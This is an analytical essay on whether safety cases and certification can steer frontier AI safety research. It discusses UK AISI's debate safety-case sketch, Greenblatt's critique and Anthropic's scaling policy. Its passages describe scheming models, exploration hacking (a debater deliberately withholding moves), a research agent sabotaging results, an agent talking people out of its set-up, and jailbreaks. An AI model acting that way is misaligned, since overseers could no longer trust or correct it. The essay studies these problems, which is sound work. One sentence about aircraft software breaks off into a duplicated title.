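# What certification needs before it can steer safety research, and what frontier AI lacks

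## How a demand for safety evidence can set a research agenda

Certification is a formal decision, by someone other than the designer, that a product meets stated safety requirements. For example, under the European regulation reproduced in *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018), from the EU aviation safety regulator EASA, the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller needs a type certificate, and later changes to that design need certification too. The regulation also provides for declarations, in which a company states on its own responsibility that it complies, whereas a certificate requires the company to convince someone else.

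Before certification can steer safety research, somebody must be able to ask for evidence that does not exist yet. In aviation, nuclear power and car making, the need to convince an approver has sometimes determined which safety research people did, and the industry then used the results. Some researchers and at least one government body hope that the same pressure could direct research on advanced AI. Whether it could depends on what made it work in those industries.

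### The terms

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, and with evidence for each step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Its example objective is that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. A safety case sketch outlines such an argument for a system that does not yet exist or lacks the evidence, so that people can find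 out what is missing.

Safety rules are broadly either prescriptive, specifying what a company must build or test, or goal-setting, specifying what it must achieve and leaving the company to argue how. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), from a British association of safety engineers, works through a fictional factory press that illustrates the difference. The owner would have to put a cage around the drive belts under a prescriptive rule, but under a goal-setting rule would have to show that the machinery will not trap an operator's hands, and a cage would be one way to prevent that.

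Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a survey for the UK government, found that most regulation combines the two approaches and that there is little systematic evidence on how they compare. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether there is an empirical basis for preferring one approach and drew no definitive conclusion. Safety case regimes also still involve prescription. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, points out that the company must name the technical standards it will follow, which the regulator can then enforce.

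Prescriptive and goal-setting rules differ in who discovers that evidence is missing. Whoever writes a prescriptive rule has to know in advance what evidence to ask for, and Buhl and colleagues argue that developers then have little reason to do more than the rule requires. Such a rule can still drive research if it sets a test that no existing product passes. Under a goal-setting rule, the developer discovers the missing evidence while trying to argue that the goal has been met.

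Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to show that they do. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds such work, divides the problem into stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt and designing systems that do not attempt them.

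### From a question to a rulebook

Suppose a company wants an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself, to work inside its network. An approver asks the company to show that the agent can do this for a year without damaging anyone else's computers. No single test settles a claim that large, so the company breaks it into smaller ones. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend listing the unacceptable outcomes early on, so that "the system won't cause a catastrophe" turns into something checkable, such as a claim that the files containing the model will not leave the company's server. In this invented case the breakdown might look like this:

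```
The agent can work inside the company's network for one year
without damaging anyone else's computers.

  1. The agent's programs can reach the outside only through one gateway.
     Evidence: an outside firm tried to get round the gateway and failed.

  2. The gateway blocks every request on a written list of dangerous kinds.
     Evidence: the firm sent requests of each kind, and none got through.

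  3. On test tasks, the agent attempts nothing dangerous that the list omits.
     Evidence: reviewers read the logs of 5,000 test tasks.

  4. The agent behaves at work as it behaves on the test tasks.
     Evidence: none that the approver accepts.
```

The argument needs all four claims. The first three are that anything harmful has to leave through the gateway, that the gateway stops the known kinds of harm, and that the agent did not try the unknown kinds in testing. Without claim 4, the approver can infer very little from the testing about the year ahead. In Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram language that the SCSC standard defines, claims are rectangles, evidence sits in circles, and a hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not developed the argument for it. Claim 4 would have a diamond under it. SCSC notes that drawing the diagram does nothing to establish that the argument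 is true.

Claims 3 and 4 follow the structure that Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, in which the developer shows that the model behaves well across many reliable tests, then shows that it will continue to do so in use. The second step is hard because a capable model might behave well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out for advanced systems would take fundamental research advances.

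The gap the company has found will not necessarily lead anyone to do research. SCSC advises an author who lacks evidence for a claim to look for more and, if the search fails, to weaken the claim until the existing evidence covers it, then work back up the argument and weaken whatever depended on it. Our company could do this by having a person approve every outgoing request. The agent's own conduct would then matter much less and claim 4 would be mostly unnecessary, but the agent would be slower and less useful. A demand for evidence therefore produces research only when the approver refuses the weaker claim, or when accepting it would cost the company more than the research. The second condition may hold quite often. Buhl and colleagues note that developers have a commercial interest in safety cases with a wide scope, since those let them sell the system for more uses.

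Someone then has to pay for the research. This could be the company, the regulator, or a third party that wants the answer to be public. UK AISI's Alignment Project is an example of the third. The institute reports that the project's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Its alignment team chooses problems by sketching safety cases and looking for gaps in them.

Suppose the money funds a method for comparing what happens inside the agent during tests and at work. The company adds the result under claim 4 and returns to the approver, who accepts or rejects it. Some regimes lack this step. Hopkins, writing after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout, observed that American regulators of offshore drilling and onshore chemical plants did not judge a company's hazard plans before letting it start work. Under that arrangement, nobody would have told our company that claim 4 was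 unproven.

If the approver accepts the method, it can become part of the rules or guidance that the next applicant has to meet. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as frontier AI advances, applying what worked to later systems of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues also want hard standards where they are possible. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is a living document, and that turning it into fixed rules removes the flexibility that justified using one. Whoever is right, I think the mechanism requires only that the next developer can rely on the method, and published guidance on which arguments a regulator finds acceptable would be enough for that.

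### When steering is productive

A demand for evidence steers research productively when it causes research whose result is accepted in a safety decision and still applies to later designs. If the approver accepts the comparison method for this year's agent, but the method depends on quirks of that one model, the company gets only a single approval. A method that would work on any agent may be excellent science, but it has not yet improved any safety decision if no approver will rely on it. Later developers may have to recalibrate the method, as long as they don't have to repeat the research. The decision can also be a rejection, as when the method shows that the agent does behave differently at work and the approver turns the company down on that basis.

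The process can fail if the question becomes obsolete before it is answered. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case allows for a year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software and a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. A three-year study of claim 4 for one agent could therefore describe a model that nobody runs any more.

A demand for safety evidence can also fail because nobody is able to judge the evidence submitted. Hopkins says that accepting or rejecting a safety case takes a high level of expertise, and that without it the process becomes a rubber stamp. For frontier AI, hiring experts may not be enough, because Buhl and colleagues found that experts already disagreed about how much assurance existing techniques provide, and expected the disagreement to grow.

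The remaining failure is research that only justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what an organisation already meant to do. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to Hopkins, the air force had prepared a safety case that missed the hazards behind the crash, approved it internally, and never submitted it to an outside regulator. The official review called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". More research would not have helped much, because nobody in the process was in a position to reject the case as unconvincing.

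### Five preconditions, and a warning about them

The industries in which certification has steered research productively tend to share five circumstances:

1. Stable designs: successive products resemble one another closely enough that evidence about one bears on the next, without which research goes out of date.
2. Written specifications: someone has set down what the product must do, and how safely, in terms that a test can check, so that researchers know what would count as an answer.
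3. A regulator with technical staff: the people deciding can tell a good answer from a bad one, and can send the bad one back.
4. Operating experience: people collect records of use, faults and accidents and feed them back into the requirements, which shows whether the accepted evidence predicted anything.
5. Lead time: years pass between the moment an approver asks a question and the moment somebody needs the answer, which leaves room to do the research.

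It is easy to see the attraction of the list if one looks at aircraft software. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) *Bounding the Black Box* (2026)

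## The view that writing safety cases now will find the right research problems

In certified industries, a company finds out what evidence it lacks because it has a product to sell and an approver to convince. Some researchers think frontier AI can get the same benefit without either, by sketching safety cases for future systems and starting work on the claims that nothing yet supports. The idea developed mainly at UK AISI, under Geoffrey Irving, its research director and later chief scientist, with Jacob Pfau, Marie Buhl and Benjamin Hilton. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 paper that described trustworthiness arguments, shares much of this view. Feakins and colleagues note that AISI's sketches build directly on the kinds of argument his paper defined.

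People who hold this view think that sketches of safety cases are useful now, though none of them claims that a full case is within reach. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) said that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day. In a paper that year, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already produce rudimentary cases but would probably need research breakthroughs for future systems. AISI saw disagreement among experts as a reason to start, because a published argument gives people the same thing to scrutinise. It also wanted the sketches to be detailed even where the details were guesses, because holes are easier to find in a detailed argument than in a general one.

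### From a sketch to a research problem

In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that showing a human-level system is aligned requires a theoretical argument for why a training method works, experiments that check the theory on real models, and engineering that lowers the method's cost. Each depends on the others, but people working on one often can't see what the others need. The team thinks researchers therefore drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and neglect some that matter more to the overall goal.

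The team proposes restating each gap that a sketch exposes as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and funding specialists there who don't work on alignment. The team says that most of these problems can be understood without a full picture of the safety case, and that there are enough of them to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there are now.

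One such problem is "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the inputs on which a model that behaves well in testing would behave badly. This gives people who study the insides of neural networks a much narrower goal than understanding the entire network. People who design training methods can assume that somebody else will solve this problem and work on their own part.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a team that looks for future abilities that would let a model defeat the monitoring and access limits around it. The team does this partly by sketching safety cases, and then builds tests for those abilities.

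The alignment team's first sketches make claims about honesty, because a deceptive system could hide its other problems and because the team finds honesty easier to define than other parts of alignment. To support these claims, the team wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property if its training has converged. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, presented these guarantees as a middle way between testing, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model is safe on every input, which seems too hard. It might be feasible to prove something about the end point of training and then collect evidence that training reached it.

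### Debate as a way of training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to debate, a technique that Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018. It was the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and the first to rest mainly on theory about training rather than on test results.

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good, which stops working when people can no longer tell which outputs are good. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an expert answer when the other debater points it out, rather than find it unaided.

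An argument can be too long for a person to assess in full. In the recursive form of debate, the debaters pick one disputed step, break it into smaller steps, and repeat this with one of those until they reach a claim that a person can decide. The result on this single path is taken as the result for the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, which is evidence about who the better player is even though it follows only one line of play. A dishonest debater risks its opponent going straight to the step where the answer fails.

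In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power who play optimally under cross-examination can answer any question in NEXP for a judge who needs only polynomial time. NEXP includes problems where even checking a proposed solution takes exponential time. Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem this causes. A dishonest debater can make an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. In earlier versions of debate, an opponent who couldn't identify the flaw couldn't win.

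The sketch assumes a newer version, prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability, and the prover then chooses where the debate goes next. The designers chose rewards meant to make obfuscated arguments lose. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that this worked but listed it as an open question. There was also little experimental evidence at the time. Debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when judges and debaters knew about the same amount.

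### The research agent in the sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send it questions that would each take a person five to fifteen days. It works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The danger is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in the paper. Buhl and colleagues leave out malware and escape for simplicity, though a real safety case would have to cover both.

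They chose this setting because a few bad actions in it should do little damage. Suppose a single decision can cost at most ρ, and the developers retrain the agent after every k decisions. The setting counts as low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, would be at most on the order of ρk√T. That grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Debate is an imperfect signal, and if it leaves mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes

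ρk√T + ρε′T

If we divide by T, the left-hand term still shrinks as the agent runs longer, but the other term stays at ρε′ per decision. Retraining can correct an agent that drifts from what debate taught it, but it can't remove the mistakes that debate fails to catch.

The safety case then rests on four claims:

```
The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

  1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.

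  2. Debaters at their best strategies give wrong answers
     in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.

  3. In use, the fraction of wrong answers stays below a limit, ε,
     which is somewhat higher than ε′.

  4. An agent that is wrong no more often than ε
     cannot do unacceptable harm here.
```

To support the claim about training, somebody would first have to prove that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power. The developers would then watch for gains from training to level off. But the gains might level off because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids some moves, which training then can't reinforce. For example, a debater could withhold a strong counterargument to keep it hidden from people. The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues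 say nobody knows how to get a robust one. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train the other hard against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They call their belief that exploration hacking is the main concern "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box for it empty.

Nobody can check a superhuman agent's answers against a list of correct ones, so Buhl and colleagues support the claim about wrong answers indirectly. They imagine a procedure, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every end point. M would take far too much computation to run. The safety case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, plus reasons to think that M's answers are mostly true.

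M could go wrong in several ways. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be hard to defend step by step. A debater may also get a false claim accepted by using a term in different senses in different subclaims, if no judge sees both. Human judges have systematic biases, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest things to get. They would run trial debates in mathematics, where the right answer is known, but the results might not hold in other fields.

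Training only gets close to the best strategies, so debate reproduces M with small errors. Small errors in the input probabilities must therefore not flip the final answer. Buhl and colleagues call this property stability, and they left its evidence box empty too. Prover-estimator debate gives no answer to an unstable question, so a lack of stability would make the agent less useful but not necessarily less safe.

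To support the claim about how the agent behaves in use, the developers would keep training it with the same debate rewards during deployment, and would need evidence that they had set up this training correctly.

For the claim about harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake is deliberate, and ask how many bad actions it would take to get a false paper past the checks. For illustration, if an agent performs 1,000 actions per run and at most 1% are bad on average, it would be expected to take no more than about ten bad actions in a run, which is harmless if successful sabotage takes 100. But an agent that did nothing wrong in nine runs and took 100 bad actions in the tenth would also average 1%. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, and the sketch relies on continued training to ensure that. AISI's alignment team made the general point in its 2025 post that learning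 theory normally treats leftover errors as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to make them.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only low-stakes settings, and they doubt that the most dangerous systems will be in one, because retraining afterwards doesn't help if one bad action is enough to cause a disaster. In the comments on the forum version, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a team member called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch. The concern was that people might not keep to the set-up, for example if the agent talked them out of it.

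### How much the sketch found

The institute then presented the gaps to specialists. Most of the examples below come from UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems for that field.

| Missing from the sketch | Problem for researchers |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power | The proof that a suitable estimator exists depends on an exponential-time algorithm. Prove that this is necessary, or find natural assumptions under which polynomial time is enough. |
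| Stability | In other areas of theory, "threshold theorems" show how to turn unstable computations into stable ones. Find something similar for arguments in natural language. |
| Reliable judges | Design a debate in which the estimator can block questions that exploit systematic human bias. |
| Exploration guarantees | Find a form of debate that prevents exploration hacking, and prove that it does. |

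UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* also presents the problem of models holding back to a different field. The institute's *Learning Theory* describes the related problem of a model that does well on its training objective but acts unsafely elsewhere.

UK AISI's team says these categories of problem were already known, and that the sketch clarified exactly what needs solving and which assumptions a solver may make. The team credits experiments, not safety cases, with revealing the obfuscated arguments problem. The sketch does seem to have changed the order of priorities. In a reply under the 2025 post, a member of the team wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before. This is some evidence that sketching helps people rank and sharpen known problems, but weaker evidence that it finds unknown ones.

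Defining a gap more precisely may also not make it easier to fill. One commenter on the debate sketch argued that a complete solution to exploration hacking would mean getting a model to reveal any knowledge that people can verify, which is most of the alignment problem. If that is right, the sketch has concentrated the difficulty in one problem without reducing it. Buhl and colleagues think this is at least an improvement, because lost reward can be measured against a clear training objective, whereas "scheming" is hard even to define. The commenter did say that partial solutions, for models up to some level of capability, seem very doable.

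### Why explicit reasoning might improve the choice of problems

Clymer gives the best testimony for the method, and he expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they clarify thinking. While working on them, he noticed that a fault can be too rare to show up in testing but common enough to occur in use. If a model fails once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and 100 million tasks in use will produce about 100 failures. Clymer's example is a model that occasionally reasons its way into hostility towards people, then repeats the argument to its other copies until they are all hostile. He concluded that developers may need to run a mixture of models whose faults are unlikely to coincide. Few people were working on that, and he says he wouldn't have been thinking about it either without safety cases. He still thinks someone choosing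 a job would do more good by doing ordinary alignment research at an AI company than by specialising in safety cases.

Sketches also give people outside the companies problems to work on. AISI aims to publish them where possible so that academics and civil society can inspect and build on them, and a theorist can prove something about debate without access to a frontier model. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving the institute, Irving (2026) said he had been wrong to believe that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI developer. Some work, such as training at full scale, goes most smoothly inside a company. But he thinks that the companies' safety teams consider a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that outside groups might supply the ones that work.

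A sketch can show what one approach needs, but not whether it was the right approach to sketch. UK AISI warns that its list of problems covers debate and related methods so heavily because its teams and their collaborators have worked on them, and that the level of detail does not indicate importance. Pfau answered this concern in his talk by saying that someone could swap in a different oversight method and find the same subproblems. A commenter on the team's 2025 post who did not expect debate to work agreed that the subproblems would be broadly useful. Irving described his next project as a portfolio of bets, none of them very likely to succeed.

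### What the view assumes about the preconditions

Stable designs matter less here than in certification, because the sketch is about a training method, not a particular model. Buhl and colleagues expect the structure of their argument to carry over to better versions of debate, but it may not carry over to a system built very differently. One commenter, who had other kinds of AI in mind, doubted that there would be much time between systems becoming capable enough to help and becoming radically superhuman.

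The sketch supplies part of its own specification. It defines honesty as giving correct answers and excludes questions that depend on value judgements. But it sets no limit on how often the agent may be wrong or how biased the judges may be, and an approver would care about both. Buhl and colleagues list the acceptable level of judge bias as an unresolved challenge, and someone would have to set both limits before a safety case could pass or fail.

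Sketching a safety case needs no regulator, since nobody is asking for permission. It does need competent critics, and AISI planned to fill that role itself by looking for flaws in the sketches. But researchers are under less pressure to fix those flaws than they would be in certification, because they don't lose a licence if they ignore them.

The team offers theory and experiments on today's models in place of operating experience. For example, it proposes that one group secretly train bad goals into a model, and that people who don't know what was done then apply an alignment method to see whether it removes those goals. The team admits that such evidence can mislead, because alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily check, which would hide the failures that matter.

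The view depends most on lead time. AISI wanted to begin well before anyone could write a full safety case, and it counts on many people working in parallel to make up for a lack of time. The view's leading advocates have since become more worried. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team were founding a nonprofit because "alignment is not on track". The organisation, whose founders include Irving and Pfau, is now called Resolution. Reed interviewed Irving that month for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and summarised him as saying that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' alignment plans will work.

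Resolution's founders are considering whether automated research could speed things up enough. The agent in the sealed datacentre was meant for that kind of work, so anyone hoping to gain time this way would first need a good answer to sabotage.

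## The view that the demand comes too early

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the hope of gaining time through automated research well before Resolution's founders took it up. In January 2025 he estimated how many years such research would add, as part of an argument that AI companies probably won't complete convincing safety cases in time. He expected them to build the dangerous systems anyway. If he is right, people who plan their research around safety cases may be preparing for a decision that nobody will make.

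### What a convincing case would have to show

Greenblatt wrote about "high-assurance" safety cases, which are arguments that outsiders can audit and that show an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He guessed that if there were no pressure from others, going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable at a risk of 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime, and he had some sympathy for 1%. Both limits are far looser than Buhl and colleagues' example limit of one in ten million a year.

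The systems Greenblatt had in mind would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task that can be done remotely. The company would have to show that nobody could steal such a system, since it can't control a stolen copy. Greenblatt thought this very likely meant withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls SL5. He doubted that any company would reach it within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

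The company would also have to show that the system isn't scheming, which means hiding its own aims while behaving well under observation. Greenblatt considered a case where the evidence was unusually good, with the system's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all pointing towards safety. He gave this perhaps a 15% chance, and even then he would still put the probability of scheming at about 3%. Getting from there to 0.25% would take a further reduction of about twelvefold. Some of that could come from AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system so that it can't do much harm even if it is scheming. But he saw perhaps a 40% chance that control couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without unacceptable sacrifices, and that reduction would still leave 0.3%.

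Part of the difficulty is that a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. There might be an 80% chance that scheming isn't a problem and still no way to tell whether it is. An expert who spent a long time with all the evidence might be convinced that the system is safe, even though nobody could write an argument that an auditor could check.

To estimate how much automated research would help, Greenblatt optimistically assumed one year with AI that triples the pace of work and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. He then halved the gain to allow for delays and the burden of safety measures. This gives about six extra years of research, about five of them from the tenfold systems. The company would also need a safety case for those systems, at least to show that they weren't sabotaging the safety work. He thought this case might be harder to write than the one for their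 successors, because the company would have had little automated help by then.

His overall estimate was that companies would have less than a 20% chance of success if they built and used the first AI of this kind within four years, by about January 2029. Success means covering every system along the way that could plausibly pose an existential risk, with the total risk below 0.25%. A company that took large risks with earlier systems in order to write the final safety case would have failed by this standard.

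### Why he expected companies to go ahead

Greenblatt thought no company was likely to pause alone just because it couldn't write the case. The pause would probably last many years, and unless a government or an agreement imposed it on everyone, the company would probably stop being a frontier developer. He didn't think a relatively responsible company should pause in most such circumstances, because it could use its powerful but unproven systems to reduce the risk from its competitors. He expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves.

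He thought that companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might if they thought it was above 50%. He made an exception for very clear evidence, such as somebody catching a model misbehaving. This is one reason he prefers research that could reveal danger to research that could only certify safety.

Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood Research, has suggested why the field might overlook this. Company staff avoid saying how little delay their employers would tolerate, because that would make the company sound reckless. People outside avoid discussing cheap safety measures because they fear making low standards respectable or hope that an ambitious opening demand will win a better compromise. He thinks researchers therefore put far too much effort into safety cases and other costly measures, which depend on political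 will that may not exist.

### Three claims that people run together

When people say that safety cases are premature, they can mean any of these:

- Nobody can complete the safety case.
- An incomplete safety case won't change anyone's decisions.
- Working on an incomplete safety case points research in the wrong direction.

Greenblatt's probability estimate supports the claim about completion, and his account of competition supports the claim about decisions. Only the claim about misdirection bears directly on whether safety cases can steer research. A researcher can find a good problem by attempting a safety case that nobody can finish, and can solve it whether or not a company is paying attention. Decisions matter later, when somebody has to accept the result.

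### Whether anyone can complete the case

Hardly anyone disputes this claim for the most advanced systems. AISI made it in 2024. In remarks published in January 2026, Clymer did not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction-level threats from dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years. He still thought that more than 90% confidence was possible, and perhaps more than 95% if developers had a couple of years for careful research. Sam Bowman of Anthropic explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company chose the weaker term "risk report" because the field had not reached the rigour that "safety case" implies.

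Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, argue that AI lacks the basic science needed to judge its risks. They compare it with nuclear power, where the US regulator wants the designers of a new reactor to show a calculated chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and has published a guide to the techniques, assumptions and approximations acceptable in the calculation. All of this depends on an understanding of physics. In their view, judging the risk of an AI system today is like estimating a reactor's risk without understanding nuclear physics, and testing the system from the outside can't supply the missing understanding.

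Teixeira and colleagues accept that nobody can complete the safety case, but they still want people to attempt it because they think this would improve the choice of research. They call a safety case a "boundary object", a term from the study of science for something that groups with different training can work on together while each understands it differently. One of their examples is the radio transmitter in the Second World War, which was an application of electrodynamics to physicists and a design problem about inputs and outputs to engineers. A safety case could likewise give basic scientists open questions, applied scientists a reason to build particular tests, and officials a standard to put into law. Teixeira and colleagues planned to extend Irving's idea of a safety case sketch by treating each gap as an open problem in basic research, which is close to what AISI later did with debate.

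Their historical evidence for this is weaker than the proposal. They cite Pasteur, Maxwell and Shannon as scientists whose practical aims led to fundamental discoveries, but none was trying to satisfy a safety approver. The nuclear example also counts against them, because physicists understood fission before any regulator asked for a calculated accident rate.

### Whether an incomplete case changes decisions

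Anthropic's own safety policy has been something like a test of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, listed the protections the company needed before its models reached given levels of capability, and committed it to pause if it fell short. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, complained that the company had quietly weakened a security requirement about a week before announcing that it had the protections for that level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company now argues some commitments only make sense if other companies match them. Greenblatt had described this competitive pressure a year earlier.

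The policy did affect smaller decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the rewrite, which he had led at Anthropic. He thinks that without the old policy, the company would not have built some of its defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. He also says that a written report on those safeguards influenced routine choices. When someone proposed loosening a safeguard, a colleague would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next version. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was less impressed, and estimated that someone with about ten hours could still jailbreak basically any model.

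AISI could reply that its sketches don't depend on companies' restraint, because it uses them to choose problems for its own staff and for academics. That answers the objection about choosing problems, but it doesn't explain who will use the solutions. If Greenblatt is right about competition, companies will use only those that require little sacrifice.

### Whether an incomplete case misdirects research

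Greenblatt attacks the method most directly in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a later post on Redwood Research's blog. He argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe, which makes them worse at judging whether it is. He expects the effect to be stronger when the company wouldn't stop anyway, since there will be pressure to make the company look good. A reader of the post doubted that the frame makes much difference, because calling the document a risk report wouldn't give its writers much more reason to discuss extreme dangers.

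Karnofsky's experience suggests that the consequences matter more than the frame. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it concluded that a model had crossed certain thresholds and its protections were inadequate. He felt strong pressure to conclude otherwise, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Any approver who can refuse an application puts the applicant under the same pressure, which is a difficulty for certification generally. Under certification, though, somebody other than the applicant makes the judgement.

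Outside criticism seems to help with incomplete cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the company's first report on the risk of sabotage by its own model. Both endorsed the conclusion but questioned parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic reported that the drafting and the reviews led it to "substantially revise" its threat models, its accounts of how harm could occur. A company's description of its own exercise is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing these cases only teaches people to defend what they already believe.

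Greenblatt also worries about tests that are useful only if they come out well. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and they have a test that a harmless model passes half the time and a scheming model passes 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Result | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| The model passes | about 2% |
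| The model fails | about 32% |

Passing this test would greatly help a safety case, but failing it would probably change nothing at a company willing to go ahead at 20%. The test would appeal to someone filling gaps in a safety case, while Greenblatt would prefer one whose bad result could persuade people outside the company, or one that helps developers choose between safety techniques.

Karnofsky saw a different kind of misdirection in Anthropic's old policy. Its next level implied protecting models against theft by state-backed attackers, which he thought the company couldn't do in time without something like a pause. Staff could either attempt long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far off. He also worries that the emphasis on preventing model theft drew effort away from ordinary security work. He concluded that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious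 but achievable, and that goals derived from "whatever would make risks very low" often aren't.

AISI would probably answer that it breaks the large goal into problems that specialists can make progress on, without giving any of them a company's deadline. That is reasonable for most of the problems on its list, but less convincing for exploration hacking, the gap in the debate sketch that may contain most of the original difficulty.

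Shlegeris complains more broadly that safety cases come from the wrong industries. Aircraft and reactors are hard to make safe because they have so many parts, though engineers can understand and test each one. With AI, he expects the danger to come from people or AI systems trying to defeat the safeguards, and from a model whose workings nobody understands, so methods for managing complexity might not carry over. One commenter replied that being unable to rule out a hostile system is a gap in skill that alignment research exists to close. The debate sketch at least shows that a safety case can include an adversary, since it treats every remaining mistake as deliberate.

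Greenblatt's objection to steering is fairly narrow. In the January 2025 post, he allowed that an organisation might reasonably use safety cases to target its own safety work, leaving aside any effect on other organisations. AISI uses them in much this way. Some of AISI's research problems also pass his test, because researchers who find an input that makes a well-behaved model misbehave have produced evidence of danger. It is harder to say whether he would count a theorem about the stability of arguments as such evidence.

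### Risk reports as the alternative

Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports. These collect the evidence about a company's current and near-future level of catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the evidence can't rule out. A report needn't conclude how large the risk is. Independent experts would check it, say whether the company had removed important evidence before publication, and ask for more information where needed. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report. A commenter on the forum version of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* added that these reports could have their own schedule, while safety cases will probably appear only with new models.

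Greenblatt discusses the objection that risk reports relieve developers of the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, requiring proof of danger rather than proof of safety seems to favour continuing over stopping. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects that demanding safety cases would produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action. As a compromise, he suggests that a company might include a safety case in its risk report, where others can criticise it.

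Clymer reached a similar position on policy. He said in early 2026 that risk reports are the better framing in the near term, because safety cases take more work and put a more restrictive gate on AI development. He also thinks writing safety cases clarifies researchers' thinking, so he wants people to use them for that purpose while the public, for now, asks companies for risk reports.

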